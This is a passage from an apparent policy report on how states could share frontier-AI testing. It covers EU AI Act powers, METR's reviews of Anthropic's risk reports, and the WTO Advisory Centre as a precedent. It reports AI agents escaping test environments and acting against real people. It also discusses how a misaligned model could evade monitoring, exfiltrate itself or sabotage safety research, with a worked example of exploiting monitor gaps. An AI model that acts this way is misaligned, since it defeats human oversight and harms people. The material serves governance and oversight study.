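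By the end of the year, the AI Security Institute again had some deep access to models from at least one company. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot arrange. The institute wrote that it expected to test other companies' frontier models "in the future".

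### What a shared centre should expect

Britain had almost every advantage that a shared centre could have, including skilled staff, money, a signed agreement and a close alliance with the host state. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, believes the British institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. These advantages did not prevent the interruption, although the alliance probably helped to end it. Either the developer or the host state can stop a test, so a shared centre would need the consent of both. A centre owned by low-resource states would have far less influence in Washington than a British minister has.

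The American reason is a serious one. A government that knows a model can find holes in its networks has good cause to repair them before other countries get access to the model, and each additional tester raises the risk of an accident. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that during one of its own routine cyber evaluations in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A centre that answered to twenty governments would have to persuade the host state that it could contain a model at least as well as Britain can.

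Analysts disagree about whether the episode was the start of a pattern. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the first report about Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The quick reversal counts against this view, but the June export controls support it. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* also cites a CNBC report from August that companies needed government approval to join Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes. The White House called participation voluntary.

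A centre that planned only to test unreleased models could therefore suddenly have nothing to test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to guard against this by doing more work that needs no privileged access, such as maintaining Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. The equivalent for a shared centre would be testing released models in its members' languages.

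### The European Commission's powers

The EU has the legal power that Britain lacks. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers.

The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with a company about its internal tests and safeguards, and demand documents. Article 92 of the Act then lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the company has met its obligations, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Act presumes that a model could pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

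The office must consult a board of member-state representatives before it evaluates a model. Its request for access must give the legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and state the fines for refusing. The Commission can ask for access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, and the Act mentions source code. It may also appoint independent experts to do the testing. Depending on what they find, it can require the company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can be fined just for refusing access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

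So far the Commission seems to have used only the early steps. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies, possibly that month. The Commission had probably not yet used its power to compel access to a model.

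The EU's powers also have a gap before a model's release, where Britain's arrangement was strongest. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would struggle to demand a model that a company had not yet released or had never offered in Europe. Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use in September, may have been such a case. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after months of talks, but it did not get Mythos 5.1. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so its wait is weak evidence about the new powers, though it does suggest that being European was not enough to get a model quickly. And if the American government forbade a company to share a model, the Commission could punish the company but could not obtain the model.

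Some researchers doubt that the Commission will use its powers fully against the largest developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument of Anton Leicht, who considers such enforcement politically fragile and expects middle powers to achieve more by governing how people use AI. Whether countries outside Europe would benefit is also disputed. One argument is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere while writing thorough documentation for Europeans and giving everyone else the minimum. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for these models change the model itself, so a company that has adopted them has little reason to maintain a less safe version for a country such as Malawi.

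### The law outside Europe

Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. They reviewed laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills provision by provision, covering systemic risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions, and incident reporting. They also recorded which provisions they had confirmed were absent.

Outside the EU, they found no jurisdiction that legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Jurisdictions lack legal force more than interest. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Nearly all the evaluation bodies lacked power to act on what they found. Most binding duties fell on companies that deploy or buy AI, because existing regulators already supervised those companies.

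The study is a working paper, and its data stop at 30 July 2026, before Australia announced its plan to penalise companies that refuse independent checks. Schwab and colleagues also found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in the sample. Drafts give testers no access today, but a group of states could adopt one together.

### Making sales conditional on testing

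States could refuse to let a company sell its models until their shared centre had tested them. This is a weak threat from a small state acting alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer earns $10 million a year in each of twenty countries and estimates the cost of giving a tester deep access at $60 million, counting engineers' time, the risk of leaks and the precedent. It would rather leave one country than pay that. If all twenty countries make the same demand and accept the same evaluation, refusing would lose the developer $200 million a year, while granting access would still cost it only $60 million in total.

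In general, a developer that cares only about money will agree when

*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ > *C*,

where *R*ᵢ is what it would lose in country *i* and *C* is the cost of access. In this example at least seven countries have to hold firm. Each of them has a reason not to, because its citizens and businesses want the product and the developer can offer it a separate deal. Pressure from the host state would raise *C*. If the American government threatened the developer with consequences for sharing a model, or the buyers with tariffs, a sum that looked comfortable could quickly turn negative for one side or the other.

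Procurement would be an easier place to start, because a ministry can put conditions in a contract without regulating a whole market. Twenty governments could agree on one clause requiring the supplier to give their centre time to test a new version before ministries switched to it, to notify them of changes to the model, and to report incidents. A state would have leverage only over what it buys, which in a poor country may not be much. The clause would also apply only to the product in the contract, so it would not cover an internal agent like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

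### Relying on another authority

A centre could instead rely on tests by an authority that already has access. This costs little, and Australia has moved towards it. Britain's AI Security Institute announced that it and Australia's institute agreed in May 2026 to work together on best practices in evaluation and to share research findings. A government could learn a good deal from such findings without securing any models or dangerous test questions itself.

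It would also inherit every weakness in the other authority's position. When Britain lost access to new models, any partner relying on British results for them would have had to wait too. The American institute is closer to the developers, but it also works through agreements with them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated terms with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute tests for American security, so it has no particular reason to check whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa.

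The Commission looks like the better long-term partner because its access has a legal basis. Its power to appoint independent experts might even allow specialists from a shared centre to take part in an evaluation, provided they met the EU's conditions and could protect confidential information. But EU confidentiality rules would apply to the results, and countries outside the EU would have no right to see them. A centre that worked with several authorities would at least be less likely to lose all its access than one that relied on a single ally.

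### Testing open-weight models

A centre can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. Once it has downloaded the weights, it can examine the model's internals, train it further, remove its safeguards and repeat a test ten years later, and the developer cannot monitor the tests or withdraw the copy. The American government's pre-release review covers only closed models for now, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

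The centre would need chips, though. Small models run on ordinary servers, but the most capable ones are far larger than the Gemma model that Kenya could run on a single GPU. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Holding it requires thirteen 80-gigabyte GPUs, and running it takes more memory still. Twenty states could share such a cluster much more easily than each could buy one.

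Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks at the start of December. The gap in cybersecurity is wider. In July the AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months.

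In the British institute's tests, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. If it doubled every four months, a six-month lag would mean that closed models could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long (2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8). The comparison also leaves out models that companies have built but not released.

A centre's findings on open-weight models still give a rough minimum for what closed models can do. If a downloadable model can plan a convincing fraud in Kiswahili, the best closed models probably can too, once someone gets past their safeguards. But when an open-weight model cannot do something, a closed model that is half a year ahead or had different training data may still be able to.

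The finding also matters in its own right, because criminals can download the same weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes. A government should therefore assume that somebody will use an open-weight model without its safeguards, so the centre's tests of the unprotected model are the relevant ones.

Much of what a government wants to know about a closed model can't be learned by testing an open one. Safeguards on a closed model often include separate filters that run on the company's servers, and the model's behaviour as an agent depends on the company's tools and monitoring. An Australian minister can't learn from tests on Kimi, an open model, whether OpenAI kept adequate logs or whether Anthropic's staff would notice a model misbehaving inside the company. Outsiders need the developer's internal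 documents to find that out.

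## Checking a developer's safety report: METR and Anthropic

On 20 October 2026, three researchers at METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of one section of an Anthropic risk report. They worked from an internal version that the public can't see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend). The researchers thought the claim was probably true but that the report did not come close to proving it.

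### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic published the report on 14 August, with a cut-off date of 15 July. The company raised its rating of the same risk from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The misalignment section covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that was slightly more capable overall and that Anthropic has no plans to release.

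The rating sums up a long argument. The report lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. It might do deliberately poor work on safety research, for example, or hide weaknesses in code, copy itself to computers outside the company, or undermine decisions in a major government. For each kind of misalignment, the argument comes down to roughly this product:

risk = chance that the model is misaligned in this way × harm it would then do × chance that nobody stops it

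Anthropic has already seen some kinds of misaligned behaviour. For these, the first factor is high, so the argument depends on the other two. For severe, hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does, the argument depends mostly on the first factor being very small.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning they probably could not work against the company's oversight without leaving traces. Several later claims rely on this one. For example, Anthropic looked for signs of severe misalignment and found none, but this is reassuring only if its monitoring would have detected them.

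### What METR read and concluded

The review drew solely on an internal report that Anthropic wrote, so strictly speaking it was not verification. Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto it or cut parts of it, but did neither. The company's feedback led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. Limited capability protects people even from a misaligned, poorly monitored model, but this protection shrinks with each stronger model. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had released Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so a government could not simply apply the rating to the products its ministries were using.

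Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. The second admission matters a good deal to anyone relying on the review. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low. If reviewers would say "low" in 95% of the cases where that is true, but also in 60% of the cases where the risk is higher, their verdict raises the reader's confidence only to 86%. If they would wrongly say "low" in just 10% of the higher-risk cases, it would rise to 97%. (These numbers are invented; nobody has measured how often such reviews are wrong.)

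Much the same thing had happened in the spring, when METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the report. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing answer as a "no" in its staff survey. A shared centre would likewise do well to give separate verdicts on whether a claim is likely to be true and whether the developer has supported it.

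### Evidence the public can't see

Some examples in the internal report did not appear in the public one. They led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic is fairly frank about its monitoring in the public version. About half of the text from its agent tools reaches a monitor at some point, and staff read about 50 flagged sessions a week. The company admits that coverage is incomplete and that there are simple ways to disable the system. It withholds the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and training data, where a future model might learn them. That is a sensible precaution, but a ministry with only the public version could not tell how bad the gaps were.

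The size of the gaps can change the conclusion. Suppose a model makes five separate attempts at something harmful, each with a 50% chance of reaching the monitor, and the monitor catches 80% of the attempts that reach it. The chance of catching at least one attempt is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If weaknesses that the public can't see cut the monitor's catch rate to 40%, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A model with information about the gaps could make all five attempts there, and the company might catch none.

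Anthropic says in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that it redacts passages that would make misuse easier, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. It shows the redacted text to some outside reviewers and asks them whether the redactions are appropriate. In the public version of its February report, Anthropic replaced even the title of one appendix in the contents list with "[Appendix redacted]".

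A confidential annex can therefore be useful evidence for a state that never reads it, if someone the state trusts has read it and can explain how it affected the assessment. METR has worked this way since its first review of this kind. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions so the reviewers could compare them, then answered questions in writing and in conversation. For the February report, Anthropic shared a supplement that included an internal review of the report and some monitoring results, according to the updated version of METR's spring review.

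### More access, less to publish

Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement, promising a METR team "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in the company's offices and use its equipment. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require them to remove sensitive details.

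The first results came out on 5 November. Drawing on the private report and a large amount of other internal data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It added that these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, a conclusion Anthropic had not reached.

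Readers can check only part of this work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

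So METR's conclusions in November were based on far more evidence than in October, but outsiders could inspect less of it. A poor state would have to trust METR's interpretation of the rest, unless a shared centre had its own reviewer with the same access.

### Levels of assurance

"Independently reviewed" could mean anything from a few days with a public document to months inside a company. To distinguish such reviews, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. The paper's lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The levels differ from AEF-1, which sets conditions for carrying out a single evaluation.

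An audit at AAL-1 takes weeks, relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly concerns one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the highest level in current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. An AAL-2 audit takes months. Auditors read unredacted safety arguments, interview staff and examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. AAL-2 is the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-3 auditors would rely even less on trusting the company, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception by the company that would affect the result. Neither level is feasible yet.

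A review of public documents alone would not reach even AAL-1, because an audit in this sense requires non-public information. Confidential documents could support AAL-1 if the centre could also question the developer and test the system. METR's October review had only the report, so it probably falls somewhat short of AAL-1. Continuing access to staff, records and systems could support AAL-2, and METR's team at Anthropic may be getting close to that level. The higher levels would also require such access, but a company that can choose which records to show can still mislead a resident auditor.

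Several contributors to the paper work for METR and other organisations that assess AI companies, and would benefit from more demand for audits. The paper's scale is still useful because it would stop a developer from presenting a light review as a deep one.

### One review for twenty states

Suppose twenty states asked a shared centre to review the August report. "The risk is low" is too broad to check, so the reviewers would first break it into parts and write down what evidence would test each one. For five of the eight main claims, the result might look like this:

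| Part of Anthropic's argument | Evidence that would test it | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Models probably can't evade oversight without leaving traces | Tests of hidden reasoning and of evading monitors | Anything about Model 2 |
| Known misalignment is unlikely to do great harm | Full records of incidents | Whether the company left any out |
| Anthropic would probably stop harmful actions by models it uses internally | Monitoring coverage, results of mock attacks, records of the response | The specific weaknesses |
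| The eight pathways cover the main dangers | The reasoning in the report | Very little; any competent reader can propose a ninth |
| Deliberately engineered misalignment is a low risk | Access controls, training records, interviews | Almost everything |

For the second row, a centre could look beyond the developer's own evidence. When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts from an incident involving Mythos 5 during cyber tests at the British AI Security Institute. The centre could ask the institute for its account and compare it with Anthropic's.

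Other facts come out only if the company volunteers them. The Next Web found in the same risk report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors. The gap lasted eleven months, until April 2026, and testing the public product would not have revealed it. The centre should label claims about such internal matters "not checked", even when the company's account sounds plausible.

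The reviewers would then send the developer one list of questions on behalf of all twenty states. There is a precedent in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), which describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered when METR evaluated GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. For Anthropic's report, the centre might ask:

- How many mock attacks did the monitors miss, and how hard did the attackers try?
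- Which models, monitors or permissions have changed since 15 July, and would any of the changes alter the rating?
- The report considers the danger to "major governments". Does the same reasoning hold for a small ministry that uses Claude and has no monitoring of its own?
- Did any internal reviewer disagree with the rating?

The answers would still be the company's own claims, but a specific answer is easier to test later than a general assurance. If the company refused to answer, the centre could report that publicly. Interviews with staff would help to test the answers, though a developer may object to outside reviewers speaking to its staff unsupervised.

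For each part of the claim, the published review would give the evidence the centre saw, its two verdicts and whatever it could not check. It would also need a statement about redactions, which would be very useful to a government that will never see the annex. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, states that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions except where noted. The centre should also state when its findings lapse, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for any audit. A new model or a serious incident might be enough to make them lapse.

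### People and weeks

It is hard to estimate precisely how much work METR's reviews take, because they list names and dates more often than hours. The October review had three named contributors and appeared 67 days after the public report, but nobody has said how many of those days they worked on it. The pilot with four developers allowed four weeks for assessment. Earlier in 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

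A reasonable guess is that reviewing one section, including a round of questions to the developer, would take three people four weeks, or 12 person-weeks. One should know how to evaluate frontier models, another should understand security and monitoring, and the third should be good at statistics and at analyzing arguments critically. They would also need a lawyer for the confidentiality agreement and someone to explain the findings to ministries. Waiting for the developer's answers could easily extend the review to eight weeks.

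If twenty states each did this separately, it would take them 240 person-weeks, and the developer would have to answer twenty questionnaires. If the centre did it once and each state spent a week applying the findings at home, the total would fall to 32. Eight reviews a year, two for each of four developers, would take the centre 96 person-weeks, a little more than two full-time jobs.

An AAL-2 audit is a much larger job, taking six people three months, or 78 person-weeks, for a single company. Auditing four companies once a year would occupy about seven full-time specialists, and all four companies would have to grant them access. METR's progress report of June 2026 argues for assessing whole companies at regular intervals instead of reviewing each model as it comes out. Regular assessments would suit a small centre because it could plan its year in advance, and they would also cover models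 that never go on sale, such as Model 2.

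## The Advisory Centre on WTO Law

Poorer countries already share trade lawyers through the Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL), an intergovernmental organisation in Geneva. Since 2001 it has kept a small legal staff whom dozens of governments can consult for free or at a large discount. Its fees, membership and caseload are public, and economists and lawyers have argued for years about how much difference it makes.

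### Trade rights without trade lawyers

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, and its agreements give each the same right to challenge another member's tariffs, subsidies or import bans. A complaint starts with a request for consultations. If these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel to hear the case, according to the Swiss economics ministry's *Switzerland and the dispute settlement system*. The accused member has to accept the panel's jurisdiction. Until the end of 2019, either side could then appeal the panel's ruling to a standing Appellate Body.

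Small countries often lack the lawyers to use these rights. Fiji joined the WTO in 1996 and has never brought or faced a dispute. In May 2026 its trade director, Deepika Singh, told a parliamentary committee that the country had no specialised trade lawyers and that its mission in Geneva had to cover every international organisation in the city. The European Union and others have banned kava, a plant that Fiji exports, and the government wants to know whether the bans are legal. A private firm would charge 300 to 700 Swiss francs (CHF) an hour for this advice, and a full dispute could cost CHF 1 million to 2.5 million, according to Singh's testimony in the Parliament of Fiji's *Review Report on the Agreement Establishing the Advisory Centre on WTO Law* (2026).

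Other estimates are lower. EJIL: Talk!'s *From Trade to Investment*, a post on an international-law blog, cites a range of $250,000 to $750,000 from 2014. Bohanes and Garza (2012), in *Going Beyond Stereotypes*, put a difficult case with an appeal at over $1 million. They also explain why a small country can't easily solve the problem by itself. Training specialists is a poor investment for a government that will rarely need them, and trained officials tend to leave for better jobs. An exporter may offer to pay for a case, but it may then push the government towards legal arguments that suit the company and hurt the country later. (Jan Bohanes was a lawyer at the ACWL when the article appeared, so its generally favourable view of the centre calls for some caution.)

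### Founding and members

Governments signed the centre's founding treaty in Seattle on 30 November 1999. Likumi.lv hosts the full text under the misleading title *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organisation*. The treaty could take effect only after twenty members had ratified it and committed more than $6 million to an endowment and another $6 million to the early budgets. Nine rich countries pledged a total of $13 million.

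The treaty also listed the United States, Japan and France as possible donors, without specifying amounts, but none of them has joined. By 2012 the United States had been the defendant in 113 WTO disputes, more than any other member. The ACWL has thus operated without money or consent from the country its users were most likely to sue.

The ACWL's *Members* page lists 12 developed countries, which pay but may not use the service, and 46 developing countries, which can use it. Another 43 least developed countries (LDCs), the United Nations' category for the poorest states, can use it without joining or contributing, so 89 countries have access in total.

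Developing countries pay a one-off contribution when they join the Centre. Fiji's would be CHF 43,000, after members cut the contribution for small economies in 2024, and Australia and New Zealand have offered to pay it. Norway did the same for Barbados, Belize and Ghana, which joined in December 2025 (ACWL 2026). Brazil, China, Mexico and Argentina have not joined, probably because they have enough trade lawyers of their own, as Bohanes and Garza suggest.

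### What the lawyers do

Most of the ACWL's work is legal advice, which is free to users. Its *Legal Advice* page divides the opinions into three groups. Some deal with proposals in WTO negotiations and committees. Others assess whether a government's own measure would break WTO rules, often at the government's request because its ministries disagree. The rest assess whether another country's measure is open to challenge. The board may limit the free hours but has never done so.

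One opinion can help several governments. When Fiji, Costa Rica and others were negotiating an agreement on climate and trade, Costa Rica, an ACWL member, asked the ACWL whether the draft complied with WTO law. Fiji also benefited from the answer, although it was not a member.

In a dispute, the ACWL's lawyers work with the country's own officials to prepare the case, draft the submissions and argue before the panel. The officials are supposed to learn from this work. The ACWL's Technical Expertise Fund pays part of the cost of outside experts for cases that depend on facts as well as law, such as disputes about food safety or product standards. Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway have financed the fund.

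The centre also runs courses, and since 2005 it has taken in government lawyers as paid trainees, who work on real cases for nine months and then go home. The four who started in October 2025 came from Nepal, Indonesia, Côte d'Ivoire and Peru, and the centre chose them from 71 candidates, according to ACWL's *Secondees 2025-2026* (2026). One advises Nepal's law ministry on treaties, and another handles foreign barriers to Indonesian exports.

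Secondments are probably the most direct way the ACWL builds skill inside governments, but there are few of them. Seventy lawyers from 37 countries have completed or begun one in two decades, about two per country. At four places a year for 89 countries, each country would get a place about every 22 years. The centre reports that trainees return to their government jobs, but that doesn't establish how long they stay.

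### Who is in charge

All members and the LDCs sit in a General Assembly, which meets at least twice a year and approves the budget. A management board draws up that budget, appoints the executive director and supervises the endowment. According to ACWL's *Organisational Structure*, developing members nominate three of the board's six ordinary members, developed members two and the LDCs one. These members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. The board is not fully separate from governments, however, because it has included the serving WTO ambassadors of Guatemala, Djibouti and Thailand, who take instructions from their governments as ambassadors. The director hires the staff, and Britain's National Audit Office checks the accounts.

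The Assembly decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a four-fifths majority with one vote per member. If all 58 members voted today, the 46 developing ones would have 79.3% of the votes, so the twelve donors could block a proposal by all voting against it. Two more developing members would bring the share to exactly 80% and end that veto.

The ACWL's cases are better evidence of its independence than its rules. Australia became a donor in July 2011, and the ACWL later supported Honduras in challenging Australia's plain-packaging law for tobacco. It also helped Colombia defend duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, though the Netherlands was a founding donor. *Delivering International Legal Aid in the Twenty-First Century*, an essay on the centre's first twenty years by two of its own directors, credits its success to a clear mandate and a structure that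 kept its users' trust.

Users also bring disputes against each other. Of the ten most recent disputes that Bohanes and Garza counted in 2012, eight were against other developing countries. According to the ACWL's *External Counsel* page, when two users are on opposite sides, the staff normally help whichever asked first, and the other gets an outside lawyer on terms the board has set. When Guatemala challenged a Peruvian duty on farm imports in 2013, for example, the ACWL's staff worked for Guatemala and the centre supported Peru through outside counsel.

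### What a case costs

Users pay by the hour for help in disputes, at rates that depend on their share of world trade and their income. Category A covers high-income economies and those with at least 1.5% of world trade. Category B covers upper-middle-income countries and those with at least 0.15%, such as India and Pakistan, and category C covers the rest. The members converted the rates from dollars to francs in 2002 and have not changed them since.

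The board also limits how many hours the centre may charge for each stage of a case. The ACWL's *Fees* page gives the resulting maximum bills, in Swiss francs:

| Class of user | Hourly rate | Consultations and panel | With an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A (such as Hong Kong) | 324 | 191,484 | 276,696 |
| Category B (such as India) | 243 | 143,613 | 207,522 |
| Category C (such as Kenya) | 162 | 95,742 | 138,348 |
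| Least developed countries | 40 | 23,640 | 34,160 |

An LDC that takes a case through consultations and a panel will pay at most CHF 5,880 for the first stage and CHF 17,760 for the second, or CHF 23,640 in all. At CHF 40 an hour, this buys 591 hours of legal work. Hong Kong, at CHF 324 an hour, would pay CHF 191,484 for the same hours. A private firm charging the rates that Singh quoted would bill between CHF 177,000 and CHF 414,000, and could bill for more hours if the case took longer. The cap may matter to a finance ministry as much as the discount, because the ministry knows the largest possible bill before the case begins.

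EJIL: Talk! puts the centre's budget at just under $5 million, or roughly CHF 3.9 million, and its staff at nine to twelve lawyers. If each lawyer works 1,600 hours a year, an hour costs about CHF 200 to 270, including offices, training and all other expenses. An LDC therefore pays less than a fifth of the cost, and somebody else has to pay the rest. A category A member pays somewhat more than the full cost.

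Fees bring in little money. The centre took on about three new cases a year in its first two decades. If all three came from category C countries and went to appeal, the fees would total CHF 415,000, about a tenth of the budget. Bohanes and Garza write that the fees exist mainly to discourage frivolous cases.

The endowment alone does not cover the rest. At a 4% return, funding a $5 million budget would require an endowment of $125 million, about ten times what the rich founders pledged. Singh told the Fijian committee that Britain and Germany had recently given about $1 million to keep the centre running.

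### Did it bring new countries into disputes?

The best-known evaluation is by two economists, Chad Bown and Rachel McCulloch. It first appeared in 2009, and Bohanes and Garza summarise it. Bown and McCulloch compared developing countries that had the ACWL's help in disputes from 2001 to 2008 with those that did not. To measure what was at stake, they estimated the exports a country lost each year because of the barrier it was challenging.

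They found that the ACWL had brought few new countries into the system and had mostly changed what earlier users did. These countries brought more cases, more often brought them alone instead of joining a richer country's complaint, and took them further instead of accepting a poor settlement early. The countries also brought disputes over smaller sums. In disputes about anti-dumping duties (extra tariffs on imports that a government considers unfairly cheap), the average loss was about $1.9 million a year for countries with the ACWL's help and about $20 million for those without it.

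Low fees can make even a small dispute affordable, as the smallest of these cases shows. Indian duties on batteries were costing Bangladesh an estimated $315,430 a year in lost exports. Private lawyers could easily have charged more than that for the case, whereas the ACWL's fees came to about a tenth of a year's lost exports.

The tenfold gap in the averages exaggerates the centre's effect, though. Its clients tend to be small economies, which export little of any one product whoever represents them, while countries such as Brazil and China hire their own lawyers and bring disputes over much larger trade flows. The finding that countries increasingly brought cases alone is harder to explain by size. It also matters because a country that only joins other countries' complaints can't challenge a barrier that hurts only its own exports.

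Later figures support the less flattering finding. *Who Owns the Crown, the Wearer or the Bearer?* (Masiko, 2023) reports that by 2020 an LDC had brought only one of 623 WTO disputes, the Bangladeshi battery case. LDCs also make less use of the free advice. In 2025, 36 countries asked the centre for an opinion, and eight of them were LDCs (ACWL, 2026). That is under a fifth of the LDCs with access, compared with about two-thirds of the developing countries that had joined. Some gap is natural, since countries that join presumably expect to use the service, but price does not explain why LDCs use the advice less.

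Bohanes and Garza think the main obstacle is domestic. Companies know which foreign rules are blocking their goods, but in many poor countries they don't tell the government because they distrust it or doubt it can help. The government therefore doesn't know to seek legal advice. Trade volume is also part of the explanation. In 2012 the 75 WTO members that had never taken part in a dispute produced less than 4% of the membership's combined GDP, so many of them may have had few barriers worth disputing. A small country may also fear political consequences, or import too little for its retaliation to hurt anyone, as *An Environmental Agreement in a Trade Court* notes, and good lawyers can't do much about either problem.

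*Developing Country Success in WTO Disputes*, a 2013 article that took the new legal aid into account, found that measures of legal capacity did not predict success before panels. But governments with few lawyers may bring only their strongest cases, which would hide the benefit of having more lawyers. The result also does not show how valuable a legal opinion is when it persuades a government to drop a bad case or to repair its own law before anyone sues.

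### Staffing, and the case for cash instead

Masiko criticizes the ACWL for having too few staff and offering only legal help, when disputes often depend on economics or science. The expertise fund partly addresses this, but it covers only some of the cost, and only for some cases. EJIL: Talk! reports that the number of lawyers at the ACWL has fallen in recent years.

In 2008 African countries proposed a WTO fund that would pay poorer members' litigation costs so that they could choose their own lawyers. Bohanes and Garza object that similar funds at other international courts have struggled to attract donations, and that a rich country would find it awkward to pay private lawyers to sue it. They also argue that spreading the money across many short contracts would waste experience. Between 2001 and 2008 the ACWL worked for complainants in as many cases as the United States brought, so its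 lawyers had seen far more cases than any one of their clients could.

### After the Appellate Body stopped working

The ACWL has now supported countries in 74 disputes, about a fifth of the total since it opened. But the Appellate Body has not heard an appeal since 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments (Pahis, 2024, *Appeals after the Appellate Body*). A government that loses before a panel can appeal to a body with no members, which keeps the ruling from taking effect. Good representation is less valuable if the loser can avoid the result this way.

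The centre's litigation work has shrunk. It used to handle an average of sixteen cases at a time but reported five for 2025, partly because it no longer counts cases stuck in appeals that cannot proceed. Demand for new cases is also low. WTO members started 13 disputes in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026), and the centre received one new request for support. Some countries have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. The participants listed in SECO's *WTO dispute settlement* as of October 2025 include 13 of the centre's 46 developing members.

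Demand for advice has held up much better. The centre wrote 180 opinions in 2023, 228 in 2024 and 201 in 2025. Governments evidently want to know what the rules require even when they can't be sure of enforcing them.

### Would the model work for AI?

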